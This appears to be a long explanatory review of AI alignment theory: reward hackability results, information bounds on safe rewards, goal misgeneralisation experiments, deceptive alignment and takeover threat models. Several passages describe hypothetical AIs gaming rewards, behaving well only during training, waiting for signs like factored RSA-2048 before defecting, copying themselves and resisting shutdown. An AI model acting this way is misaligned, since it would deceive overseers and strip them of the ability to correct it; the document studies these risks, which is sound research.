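Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are hackable on any set of policies that includes some policy together with all small variations in its action probabilities, unless the rewards rank all the policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum, $J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$, where $F^\pi(s,a)$ measures how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward therefore has one direction in which it increases fastest. If the two directions differ and the policy can move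 a little in any direction, some small change raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because there is still room for small changes around them.

With a finite list of policies, a safe and informative proxy always exists, except when the visit counts $F^\pi$ of all the policies lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified this degenerate case.

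The standard is so strict that a reversal counts even if it barely lowers the true reward. It also counts if the overlooked policy is excellent but nobody would ever find it, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward needn't lead to hacking in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five. They also note that nobody had rigorously established the claim, made by Bostrom and others, that even a slight misspecification could be catastrophic.

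Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to what matters because it depends on the policy that optimisation produces. But a policy can earn slightly less true reward than the reference policy and do no real harm.

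Reversals can also occur when the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers agents that plan using an inaccurate model of how the world responds to them. Such an agent can prefer a policy that looks better in its model but is worse in reality. This is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. The burnt-out transmission line was a failure of this kind.

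### How much information a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy published in March 2026, addresses catastrophe directly. In its model, a designer has a true reward $r^*$, which gives every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. An outcome is a complete record of what happens, such as everything the agent will ever observe. The designer can't write $r^*$ down in full, so they give the agent a proxy $\hat r$, which they fix once, without knowing how the environment works. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

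The definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The first is the *contemporary value* $V_0$, the best expected true reward from a policy chosen in complete ignorance, which roughly represents the world before the AI arrives. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the *primordial value* $\bar V$, the best expected true reward from optimising a reward that contains no information about people's wishes. The standard deviation of the true reward in that case is $\bar\sigma$. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary target. The authors expect $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ to be close to zero and far below $V_0$. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which can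 lie anywhere between $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$.

This is a much wider category than extinction or an irreversible loss of control. An outcome doesn't have to be irreversible to qualify, and if the threshold is close to $V_0$, a modest setback would qualify.

Theorem 1 gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to reach the threshold. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that which outcomes are achievable has no bearing on which are good. Writing $q=\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ for the baseline term,

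$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{att}}\;d(V^\dagger\,\|\,q),$$

$$d(v\,\|\,q)=v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}.$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information in bits, and a fixed-length message must be at least that long to convey the proxy. The attainability $p_{att}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where this average is highest. The factor $d$ grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

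A toy case from the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is safe, with reward 1, that the others have reward 0, and that all the outcomes are divided at random into a million piles. Only one pile will be achievable, and the designer has to write the proxy before finding out which. The agent will then take the outcome in that pile with the highest proxy reward. A blind choice would be safe 1% of the time, and raising that to 50% takes about 2.33 bits of information about the pile. Since knowing what is in one pile doesn't help with another, the designer needs that much information for every pile, or about 2.33 million bits in all.

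### Putting numbers in

The 2.33 comes from setting the threshold at 0.5 and the baseline term at 0.01:

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.82-0.49=2.33.$$

Other inputs give wildly different answers. All the rows below keep the threshold at 0.5.

| Baseline term $q$ | Attainability | Minimum information | As a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 4.7 bits | Less than a byte |
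| $2^{-1000}$ | 1 in 2 | 998 bits | 125 bytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| $2^{-1000}$ | 1 in a billion | $5\times10^{11}$ bits | 62 gigabytes |
| $2^{-8\text{ trillion}}$ | 1 in a billion | $4\times10^{21}$ bits | 500 million terabytes |

The baseline term would be $2^{-1000}$ if an outcome were safe only when a thousand independent yes-or-no conditions all held, each with even odds. That isn't an absurd picture of human values. A person who picks the better of two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could collect. Sixty-two gigabytes would take about 60 comparisons from every person alive. Another source of information is the many terabytes of text that developers use to train a large language model, some of which is about what people want.

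The paper reaches its pessimistic conclusion through an example much like the power grid described earlier. A coding agent maintains an electricity provider's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then rewrites the simulator to keep passing the tests. Together, these changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch either trick after seeing it, but the paper argues that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

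They then estimate how much data it would take to specify a safe reward. A single outcome is a full record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. Any particular outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer needs a contingency plan covering perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, and specifying that many terabytes would be prohibitive.

This estimate uses the wrong quantity. As the paper's derivation shows, the factor $d$ depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to write the outcome down. If one record in a thousand is safe, about ten bits will pick out a safe one, however long the records are. The two counts agree only in the last row of the table, where nearly every bit of a terabyte record has to be right. Most of the bits in a year of grid logs record details that don't affect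 anyone's safety, such as the wording of a request or the fifth decimal place of a voltage.

### Similar outcomes have similar value

The least realistic assumption in Theorem 1 is that rewards are independent. If they were, you couldn't use the fact that a quiet year on the grid is good to predict whether the same year would be good if one email had a different subject line. Any reward model that people train on examples relies on similar outcomes having similar rewards.

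Theorem 2 relaxes this by sorting the outcomes into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same true reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but $p_{att}$ becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in the most attainable *group*.

The paper argues that grouping outcomes makes little difference. In a deterministic world, if the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. This is a very strong assumption. An agent might have one chance in a billion of producing one exact record of the coming year, but an excellent chance of producing some year in which the lights stay on. If even one group were attainable half the time, the multiplier would fall from a billion to 2, and the 62 gigabytes would shrink to 125 bytes.

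A lower bound of 125 bytes is too small for this theorem to prove that the reward is hard to write, though the true requirement could be far higher. The theorem could still prove the task hard if good outcomes are scattered among many small groups that are each hard to reach. Nobody has measured whether they are scattered this way, for the grid or for anything else.

### Weaker optimisation and second chances

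The agent in Theorems 1 and 2 knows everything about its environment and optimises without restraint. Theorem 3, which the authors call Goldilocks' Law, is about an agent on a leash. It chooses a distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\big[\text{expected proxy reward of }\pi\big]-d_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

Here $P_0$ spreads its probability evenly over the best policies that someone could choose in ignorance, and the second term penalises the agent for deviating from it. A larger $\lambda$ lets the agent optimise the proxy harder. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive $\lambda$ let the agent do better than $V_0$. The only condition is that the policies in $P_0$ sometimes differ in their true performance.

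The proof uses a proxy that combines a weak signal of the true reward with much stronger noise. Because the proxy still tracks the true reward on average, a small amount of optimisation towards it helps. The proof guarantees only this improvement, which could be minute, and gives no way to find the right $\lambda$, although according to the paper's abstract the right amount of constraint leads to "valuable outcomes".

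Engineers already use limits of this sort. They penalise a language model for drifting too far from its original version, and they stop training early. They usually then freeze the weights, so the deployed system isn't explicitly maximising any reward. The paper leaves open whether a frozen system might still behave as if it were maximising one. If it does, we can infer little from the theorems about which reward it would appear to maximise.

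The assumption that the designer writes the reward only once matters even more. In the toy case, nearly all the bits describe piles that turn out to be irrelevant. A designer who could wait to see which pile was achievable before describing it would need 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million. This is a strong argument for updating rewards as the system works, which the paper also recommends. But updating helps only as long as the agent waits for the new reward and people can still provide it.

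### Rewarding actions instead of outcomes

All three theorems apply to consequentialist objectives, in which the reward depends only on what happens. With a deontological objective, the paper's term for the alternative, the designer scores the agent's actions directly. For example, the designer might train the agent to imitate human engineers, or score each proposed change to the grid software by whether an experienced engineer would approve of it.

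This avoids the information bound because the designer no longer has to rank distant consequences. Loosening a safety limit gets a low score whether or not it would reduce recorded outages, so no one has to plan for every way the world might respond. The engineer only needs to know that loosening the limits is a bad idea.

The drawback of rewarding only actions that people recognise as sensible is that the engineer needs to know how the goal might be reached. With an outcome-based reward, people can ask for a cure for cancer without any idea how to find one, which the paper describes as the great promise of superintelligence. A system that only does what people can recognise as sensible will miss the strategies that people don't understand. This gives companies in a competitive market a strong reason to go back to rewarding results.

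An action-based reward can be unsafe even though the theorems don't apply to it. The engineer can approve a change that looks harmless but isn't, and a series of individually reasonable changes can add up to something nobody would have approved. The system may also learn to pursue some outcome of its own even though it was never rewarded for outcomes.

### The November revision

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) changes the definition of catastrophe from their March paper. The primordial value in the March paper depends on what an extremely capable agent would achieve if it optimised an unrelated goal. They call a definition of this kind, which they had used in an early version of the March paper, "problematic" because its validity depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious.

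The new definition has two different reference points. The *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, and that a very short computer program could generate. For any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, a performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

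So $\eta$ measures how much of the benefit of human activity the agent undoes. In an example on a 48-by-48 grid, people have already moved the world close to a good state and continue to improve it. The baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the good starting point and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent whose performance is 3.9 or lower has undone at least half of the benefit.

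Marklund and colleagues also describe a city that a player has spent a long time building in the video game Minecraft. A very short program can destroy the city by filling a billion cells with random blocks. The result is still much better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders is a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. Marklund and colleagues separate the two outcomes because the usual worry about AI is indifference, and only a malicious agent would aim for the worst case. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models researchers who train an agent to agree closely with human values before letting it optimise the world. Unlike Marklund and colleagues, it reserves the word catastrophe for worst-case performance.

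The new scale is better than the March one because it distinguishes a broken vase from the end of civilisation. But $V$ is still an average over possible futures, so a certain loss of a tenth of the gap gets the same value as a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it, although only the second could include extinction. The main text also contains no new information bound, so the March theorem still depends on the older reference point.

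One argument for the new baseline also counts against Theorem 1. Marklund and colleagues point out that the present state of the world contains information about what people want, because people have shaped the world and evolved to suit it, as their need for oxygen shows. Theorem 1 assumes that what is achievable has no bearing on what is good, but the futures achievable from a world that people built are not a random sample of all futures.

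### The four scenarios again

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser fits the theorems closely, since its goal never changes and nothing limits its optimisation. Recognising that paperclips are a bad goal takes very little information, but finding a fixed outcome-based reward that would be safe is much harder, and the theorems don't settle whether people could do it. Limiting the optimisation or rewarding actions rather than outcomes looks more promising in this case than trying to perfect an outcome-based reward.

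In both of Christiano's stories, people keep correcting the rewards, so the bound for a reward that is never revised applies only after the machines stop the corrections. The amount of information in the reward makes no difference for Cohen's agent, which seizes the camera.

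## Can an AI trained on correct rewards still cause a catastrophe?

The power-grid system that cut off homes to keep its reserves full had learned the wrong goal from correct rewards. This can happen because training covers a limited range of situations, and many goals earn the same rewards within that range.

### Many goals fit the same data

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that learns to book flights by studying the choices of a user called Alice. It scores each flight by weighting its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it looks for weights that reproduce her choices. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce the same choices but describe somebody who likes expensive night flights.

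| Flight | Price | Stops | At night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip, her choice | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First trip, alternative | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First trip, alternative | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second trip, her choice | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second trip, alternative | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second trip, alternative | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

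Suppose a search finds two nonstop flights, one by day at a price of 4 and one by night at 9. They score −4 and −12 under Alice's weights, but 4 and 11 under the other weights, so an assistant that has learned the other weights books the night flight, which she would hate. Alice's past choices contained no errors, but they never included a choice between two nonstop flights.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of this. Let $U$ be the training reward, $\tilde U$ some other goal, and $\mathcal S$ the set of conditions that training covers. Write $\Pi^*_\sigma(U)$ for the policies that are best for $U$ under condition $\sigma$. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if

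$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U)=\Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde U)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal S.$$

Suppose also that under some condition outside $\mathcal S$, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$. Then a training method that doesn't favor any of the equally capable systems may produce one that pursues $\tilde U$ under that condition. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this, and real training methods do favor some systems, because networks learn some patterns much more readily than others. So the theorem shows that the right goal isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that the wrong one is likely.

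### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, although the levels varied in many other ways. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

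By Ngo's test, this is a goal that generalised wrongly, since the original reward would score the new behaviour badly.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of them made the failure much rarer, and moving it in more levels helped further. Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin missed it less often than they calculated an agent unable to see the coin would, so it hadn't ignored the coin completely.

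Researchers tested whether the agent was heading for the wall by letting it pass through, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a coin on the screen made no noticeable difference to them. A single training run with a correct reward had therefore produced two different wrong goals, with the agent moving right and the critic favoring the wall.

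In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the engineers wanted it to seek yellow objects or lines, because nothing in the training distinguished the two goals.

Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper widened the definition of goal misgeneralisation to cover any learning system. Under this definition, a system misgeneralises its goal when it is able to do what its designers intended in a new situation, but its behaviour fits some other goal. Unlike Ngo's definition, this one doesn't require the network to contain a representation of the goal.

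A competent system with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could see its own score. It did worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost far fewer points.

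Most of these experiments used environments designed to produce the failure, so they show that it can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does. Outside such environments, it can be hard to tell whether the feedback was correct. OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet the model gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues first suspected that it had learned "give an informative answer" from innocent questions. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred harmful answers, in which case the reward was misspecified.

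### Predicting which goal a system will learn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 298 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a blue ring, in small mazes. Some agents had one target, and others had two in succession. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

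The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, though nothing in the training reward required this. Brown and Young scored every object using some of each agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also tended to keep goals from the first stage of training through the second, even when the second reward gave no points for them.

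To explain this, they modelled each agent with ten numbers, which training adjusts until the target reaches a fixed value $1/\tau$. If the numbers start at zero and the agent has a single target with features $\phi^{(g)}$, the value of another object with features $\phi'$ is approximately

$$V(\phi')=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'^{\top}SS^{\top}\phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi^{(g)}\rVert^{2}}.$$

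The matrix $S$ describes how strongly the network learns each feature and how much it mixes features up. If the network learned shapes twice as strongly as colours and never mixed them up, then after training on a red cross, a blue cross would have four-fifths of the red cross's value and a red ring would have one-fifth.

Brown and Young's model used one set of 57 fitted settings for all 298 agents. Settings fitted only to agents with one target also predicted the choices of agents with two. So even when the training data don't determine an agent's goal, that goal can be fairly predictable, at least in mazes, with one kind of network and one training algorithm. But Brown and Young fitted their model to many observations of agents outside the conditions the agents were trained in. Engineers can't safely collect the same observations of an AI that has its first real chance to disable human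 control.

### From a coin to a catastrophe

An agent that misses a coin harms nobody, but Shah and colleagues connect the experiments to catastrophe with a hypothetical AI that writes software. Programmers reward it for good code, which they accept by clicking a "merge" button, and the AI learns to pursue the clicks. For a long time, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks, so nobody notices that the AI is pursuing them.

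The AI also reads the internet, and eventually understands that it is a neural network whose overseers will shut it down if it behaves badly. When it is confident they won't notice, it copies itself onto other computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click the button. In a more ambitious version, it waits until it has invented technology that lets it take over the world. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but know of no technical reason why it couldn't happen.

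### Behaving well to avoid correction

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the theory behind such stories in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish things that serve a purpose from things that search for ways to achieve a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. A trained network might likewise be a collection of useful habits, or it might search through possible plans for the ones that best serve a goal stored inside it. They call the second kind of network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Training can produce one if searching is a good way to do the task, and its goal will be whatever happened to score well in training.

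Correct rewards may stop improving a learned optimiser's goal once it understands that it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The robot is rewarded for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs, of which only the first two are training. If it goes to B during training, the engineers' method changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, its goal stays the same and it can go to B in the other three. A robot that understands this will therefore go to A until training ends and to B afterwards.

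Deceptive alignment requires a system whose goal extends beyond the next adjustment to its weights. The system must also know roughly what training rewards and expect the threat of correction to end at some point. Under these conditions, correct feedback can even protect the wrong goal. The system behaves well during training whatever its goal is, so the goal no longer affects its score, and training puts little pressure on it to change.

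The theory requires many things to go wrong at once. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it isn't clear when training would favour a goal that extends across updates, and they call their analysis of how such systems develop speculative. David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, lists four properties that the theory requires, starting with goal-directed behaviour. Wheaton assumes that developers will keep training systems first on large amounts of text and then on human feedback. That order gives some reason for optimism, because a network that has already learned from text what people mean by a helpful answer could simply adopt giving such answers as its goal.

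In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger draws the opposite conclusion from the same order. If a network understands what people want before it has a good goal, training can get it to act on that knowledge by giving it the right goal, or by giving it any long-term goal plus a reason to behave. Hubinger expected text prediction alone to be less dangerous, because the objective is so simple.

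### Two arguments that training favours deception

In the talk, Hubinger assumes that training is thorough enough to force a system to understand exactly what people want. An honest system and a deceptive one then behave identically in training, so which one emerges depends on the tendencies of the training method. Nobody understands those tendencies well, so Hubinger considers two possibilities.

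With high path dependence, the result depends on the order in which a network acquires its abilities. It starts with rough goals, such as moving to the right, and training might gradually perfect them. But each correction raises the network's score less than the last, and the process would have to finish before the network learned much about its own training. Training might instead replace the rough goals with a pointer to the network's own understanding of what people want. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. The pointer would also sometimes pick out the wrong thing, and each error would lower the network's score. Finally, training might extend a rough goal into the distant future. Hubinger thinks this is the shortest of the three routes, because the network then has a reason to use everything it knows about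 what its trainers want.

With low path dependence, training arrives at much the same solution whatever happened along the way, and simple solutions have an advantage. Let $K$ be the number of bits it takes to specify a system. If every extra bit halves a system's chances, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{honest})}\approx 2^{\,K_{\text{honest}}-K_{\text{deceptive}}}.$$

Both systems need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so Hubinger compares only their goals. The goal "gold coins for ever" takes far fewer bits to specify than an exact account of what people want. A difference of ten bits would make deception about a thousand times more likely. Hubinger doesn't know whether the difference is ten bits or ten thousand, and thinks the answer matters a great deal because a ten-bit difference might be easy to overcome.

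Deception takes extra computation, because the system has to work out each time that behaving well serves its goal. A training method that strongly favoured quick computation might therefore avoid it. Hubinger doubts that developers would accept such a method. In one translation experiment, models just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data.

The comparison of goals leaves out that the deceptive system, to behave perfectly, must also contain an exact account of what people want as part of its knowledge of the world. An honest system can use the same account and needs only a pointer to it, which might be about as short as "gold coins for ever". Hubinger answers that the pointer is hard to get exactly right, whereas a deceptive system can work out what to do by general reasoning. Both arguments then depend on how hard it is to specify that pointer, and nobody has measured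 this in a realistic system. Hubinger also expects real systems to mix several kinds of motive rather than fit either version. The talk gives a reason to take deceptive alignment seriously, but I don't think it shows that deception is the default.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects alignment to fail even without deception during training. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in areas far from their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the systems' abilities will carry over to these areas but their alignment won't.

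A plausible reason for the difference is that a system can learn that its beliefs are false when acting on them fails. If it is wrong about how to build a bridge, the bridge falls down. Nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal in the same way, so a system can become better at predicting everything, including what people want, without caring any more about what they want.

The opposite argument is that alignment generalises further than abilities do. It is often easier to recognise a good result than to produce one, so a system might understand which outcomes people want long before it could bring them about. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have. If people supervise each step, they can keep supplying judgements as the system moves into new areas, but a system that does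 its own research for months gets far less correction. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic, though it suggests some approaches that might work.

A system can recognise what people want without pursuing it, so I find the optimistic case incomplete. But Soares's argument depends on a sudden gap between a system's abilities and its supervision. If the system expanded steadily into new areas, engineers would have many chances to notice that a goal had gone wrong.

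### Does a system learn to want its reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects the view that training makes systems want whatever the reward measures. If that view were right, a perfect reward would produce a perfect goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimiser if it passed up a pizza to receive the reward for eating it. Turner argues that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't produce agents that value reward in this way, because rewards only strengthen whatever computations came before them.

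Training an AI on a perfect reward does not guarantee that it will adopt that reward as its goal. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for getting coins but learned to go right. An AI also need not adopt the flaws in a bad reward. Suppose CoinRun's programmers had accidentally made a hidden corner of the level worth a thousand points, and no agent had gone there during training. The reward would be badly misspecified, but the mistake would not have affected the agent's weights.

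Turner later added that the essay covers only methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of how the world responds. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on the LessWrong forum, cites the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The reply is strongest for a system that predicts the reward of each plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction, because engineers made predicted reward its goal. But Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the predictor learned from limited data, and those data don't determine its predictions in new situations either.

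Turner's argument therefore undermines the assumption that AI systems must pursue reward, though some, including language models, may still learn to do so.

### When training never reaches the decisive situation

A reward that is correct in every situation can change a learned goal only if training continues during use. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that kept learning the whole time it acted in a small simulated forest. The agent earned a point for each tree it cut down. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best long-run strategy was to cut slowly.

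The agent first learned to cut trees as fast as it could. It destroyed almost all of them and got very little reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In another version, trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, and the agent never recovered. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent got the feedback it needed only after the damage was done. A more capable system might foresee the loss of the forest, but that would help only if the system cared about the loss.

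Christiano's warning that feedback can arrive too late also applies to deceptive systems. Hubinger treats everything before the first chance of an uncorrectable catastrophe as training, and a deceptive system behaves well throughout that period. It could even wait to misbehave until it saw evidence that its trainers would struggle to fake. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it.

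Friedl and colleagues describe one case where it matters whether scores would be correct outside training, even if the AI never receives those scores. An engineer trains an AI to say whether computer code is correct, and judges every training example rightly. The AI might learn to report whether the code works, or to report what the engineer would say. These give different answers when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer could never be wrong about any code, an AI that imitated the engineer would do no harm. But an evaluator who is always right protects people only from AIs whose goal is tied to the evaluator's judgement, and not from an AI whose goal is to run to the right.

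### Training on more situations

The CoinRun agent needed more varied training rather than a better reward, just as the grid controller needed training on colder winters. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to choose the extra situations. Standard training maximises the average score, so an agent can do badly in a rare situation with little effect on its average. The proposed method looks for the situations with the greatest regret, which is the difference between the agent's score and the best possible score, and trains the agent to make its worst regret as small as possible. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when an agent approximately maximises its average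 score, but not when it approximately minimises its worst regret. In grid-world tests, current regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, but they didn't always find the ideal policy. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly when it kept learning on levels with moved coins, even though it got no reward information there.

Engineers still have to include the differences that matter in training. Shah and colleagues point out that many things stay fixed throughout any training period, such as the absence of a major world war, and a goal may depend on one of them without anyone knowing. Hubinger and colleagues add that as the intended goal becomes more complex, it gets exponentially harder to rule out every simpler one. There are $2^n-1$ possible descriptions shorter than $n$ bits. But a single well-chosen situation can rule out a huge number of goals at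 once, so the task is less difficult than it sounds.

Deceptive alignment is harder to correct through training. Engineers can stage a fake opportunity to escape and penalise any system that takes it. Hubinger expects this to catch some early deceptive systems, but thinks the penalty would mostly teach them to be more suspicious. Tools for examining a network's internal workings might do better, because they could distinguish two goals that produce the same behaviour.

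### Catastrophe by mistake

A system with a good goal can also cause harm if it fails to predict the effects of its actions, like the grid controller that burned out a transmission line. DeepMind's 2025 safety paper covers such mistakes only briefly. It says that testing and other standard safety engineering, which already make severe harm from human mistakes rare, should work about as well for AI mistakes. Nobody is trying to defeat the precautions, and a system trying to avoid harm will help people find the fault.

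This is reasonable where people can try things on a small scale first, but less reassuring when even the first trial could have full-scale effects. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine that spreads by itself through wild animals, and both the AI and its human reviewers believe it is safe. A staged launch doesn't help much if the vaccine can't be recalled, nor do independent checks if the checkers are copies of the same model or learned from the same incomplete biology. The mistake could be irreversible even though nobody intended it. Better science would help, as would a rule against releasing anything that people can't take back.

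### How these scenarios sort

The verdicts below take humanity as the principal and keep each story's own assumptions about what the system has learned.

| Scenario | Correct training feedback | Reward correct everywhere | Reason for the second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI that wants people to click "merge" | Not prevented | Partly prevented | Helps if training continues and corrects the goal before the AI can resist |
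| Deceptive alignment | Not prevented | Not prevented | The system behaves well until correction can no longer reach it |
| The sharp left turn | Not prevented | Partly prevented | Helps if training keeps pace with the system's new abilities |
| A catastrophic mistake | Not prevented | Not prevented | The system lacks a fact that the reward can't supply in advance |

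## Which scenarios combine flawed rewards with goals that generalise badly?

DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* classifies five of its ten threat models as having two technical causes: people reward some of the wrong behaviour, and the system learns a goal that goes wrong in new situations. The review team remarked that all five would still hold if either cause were removed, which would mean that correct rewards alone would prevent none of them. That is true of three. The other two, by Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, would still hold without the flawed rewards, but most of each scenario would not hold without the bad generalisation.

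### A planner with the wrong measure

Rohin Shah's threat model is the simplest of the five. It crudely treats training as a search that keeps whatever random changes improve a score. Shah argues that a long search on difficult tasks will find a network that behaves roughly like a planner, because planning helps with almost everything. A planner lists possible plans, predicts what each would lead to, rates the predictions with some measure $M$, and carries out the plan with the highest rating. Doing all of this literally would take more computation than any real network has, so the network would approximate the process.

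Suppose $M$ counts paperclips. Printing nonsense forever produces none. Ordering paperclips with the designers' money produces about a million before the designers notice and switch the system off. Under a third plan, the system obeys people while secretly looking for a security hole, copies itself into other data centres, makes sure nobody can shut it down, and only then makes paperclips. This produces an astronomical number, so the planner chooses it. The same reasoning applies to any measure that differs from what people want and keeps rising as the system gets more resources.

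Shah's model needs only one of the two causes, because $M$ may match a reward that people specified wrongly, or it may be something that went along with the right reward in training. The model's weak point is that the plan to take over is much more complicated than the other two, so a real system may be less likely to generate it.

### Carlsmith's six claims

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks the case for catastrophe into six claims, each of which assumes the ones before it. The claims are about AI systems that outperform the best humans at important work such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by having power over people.

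1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
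6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

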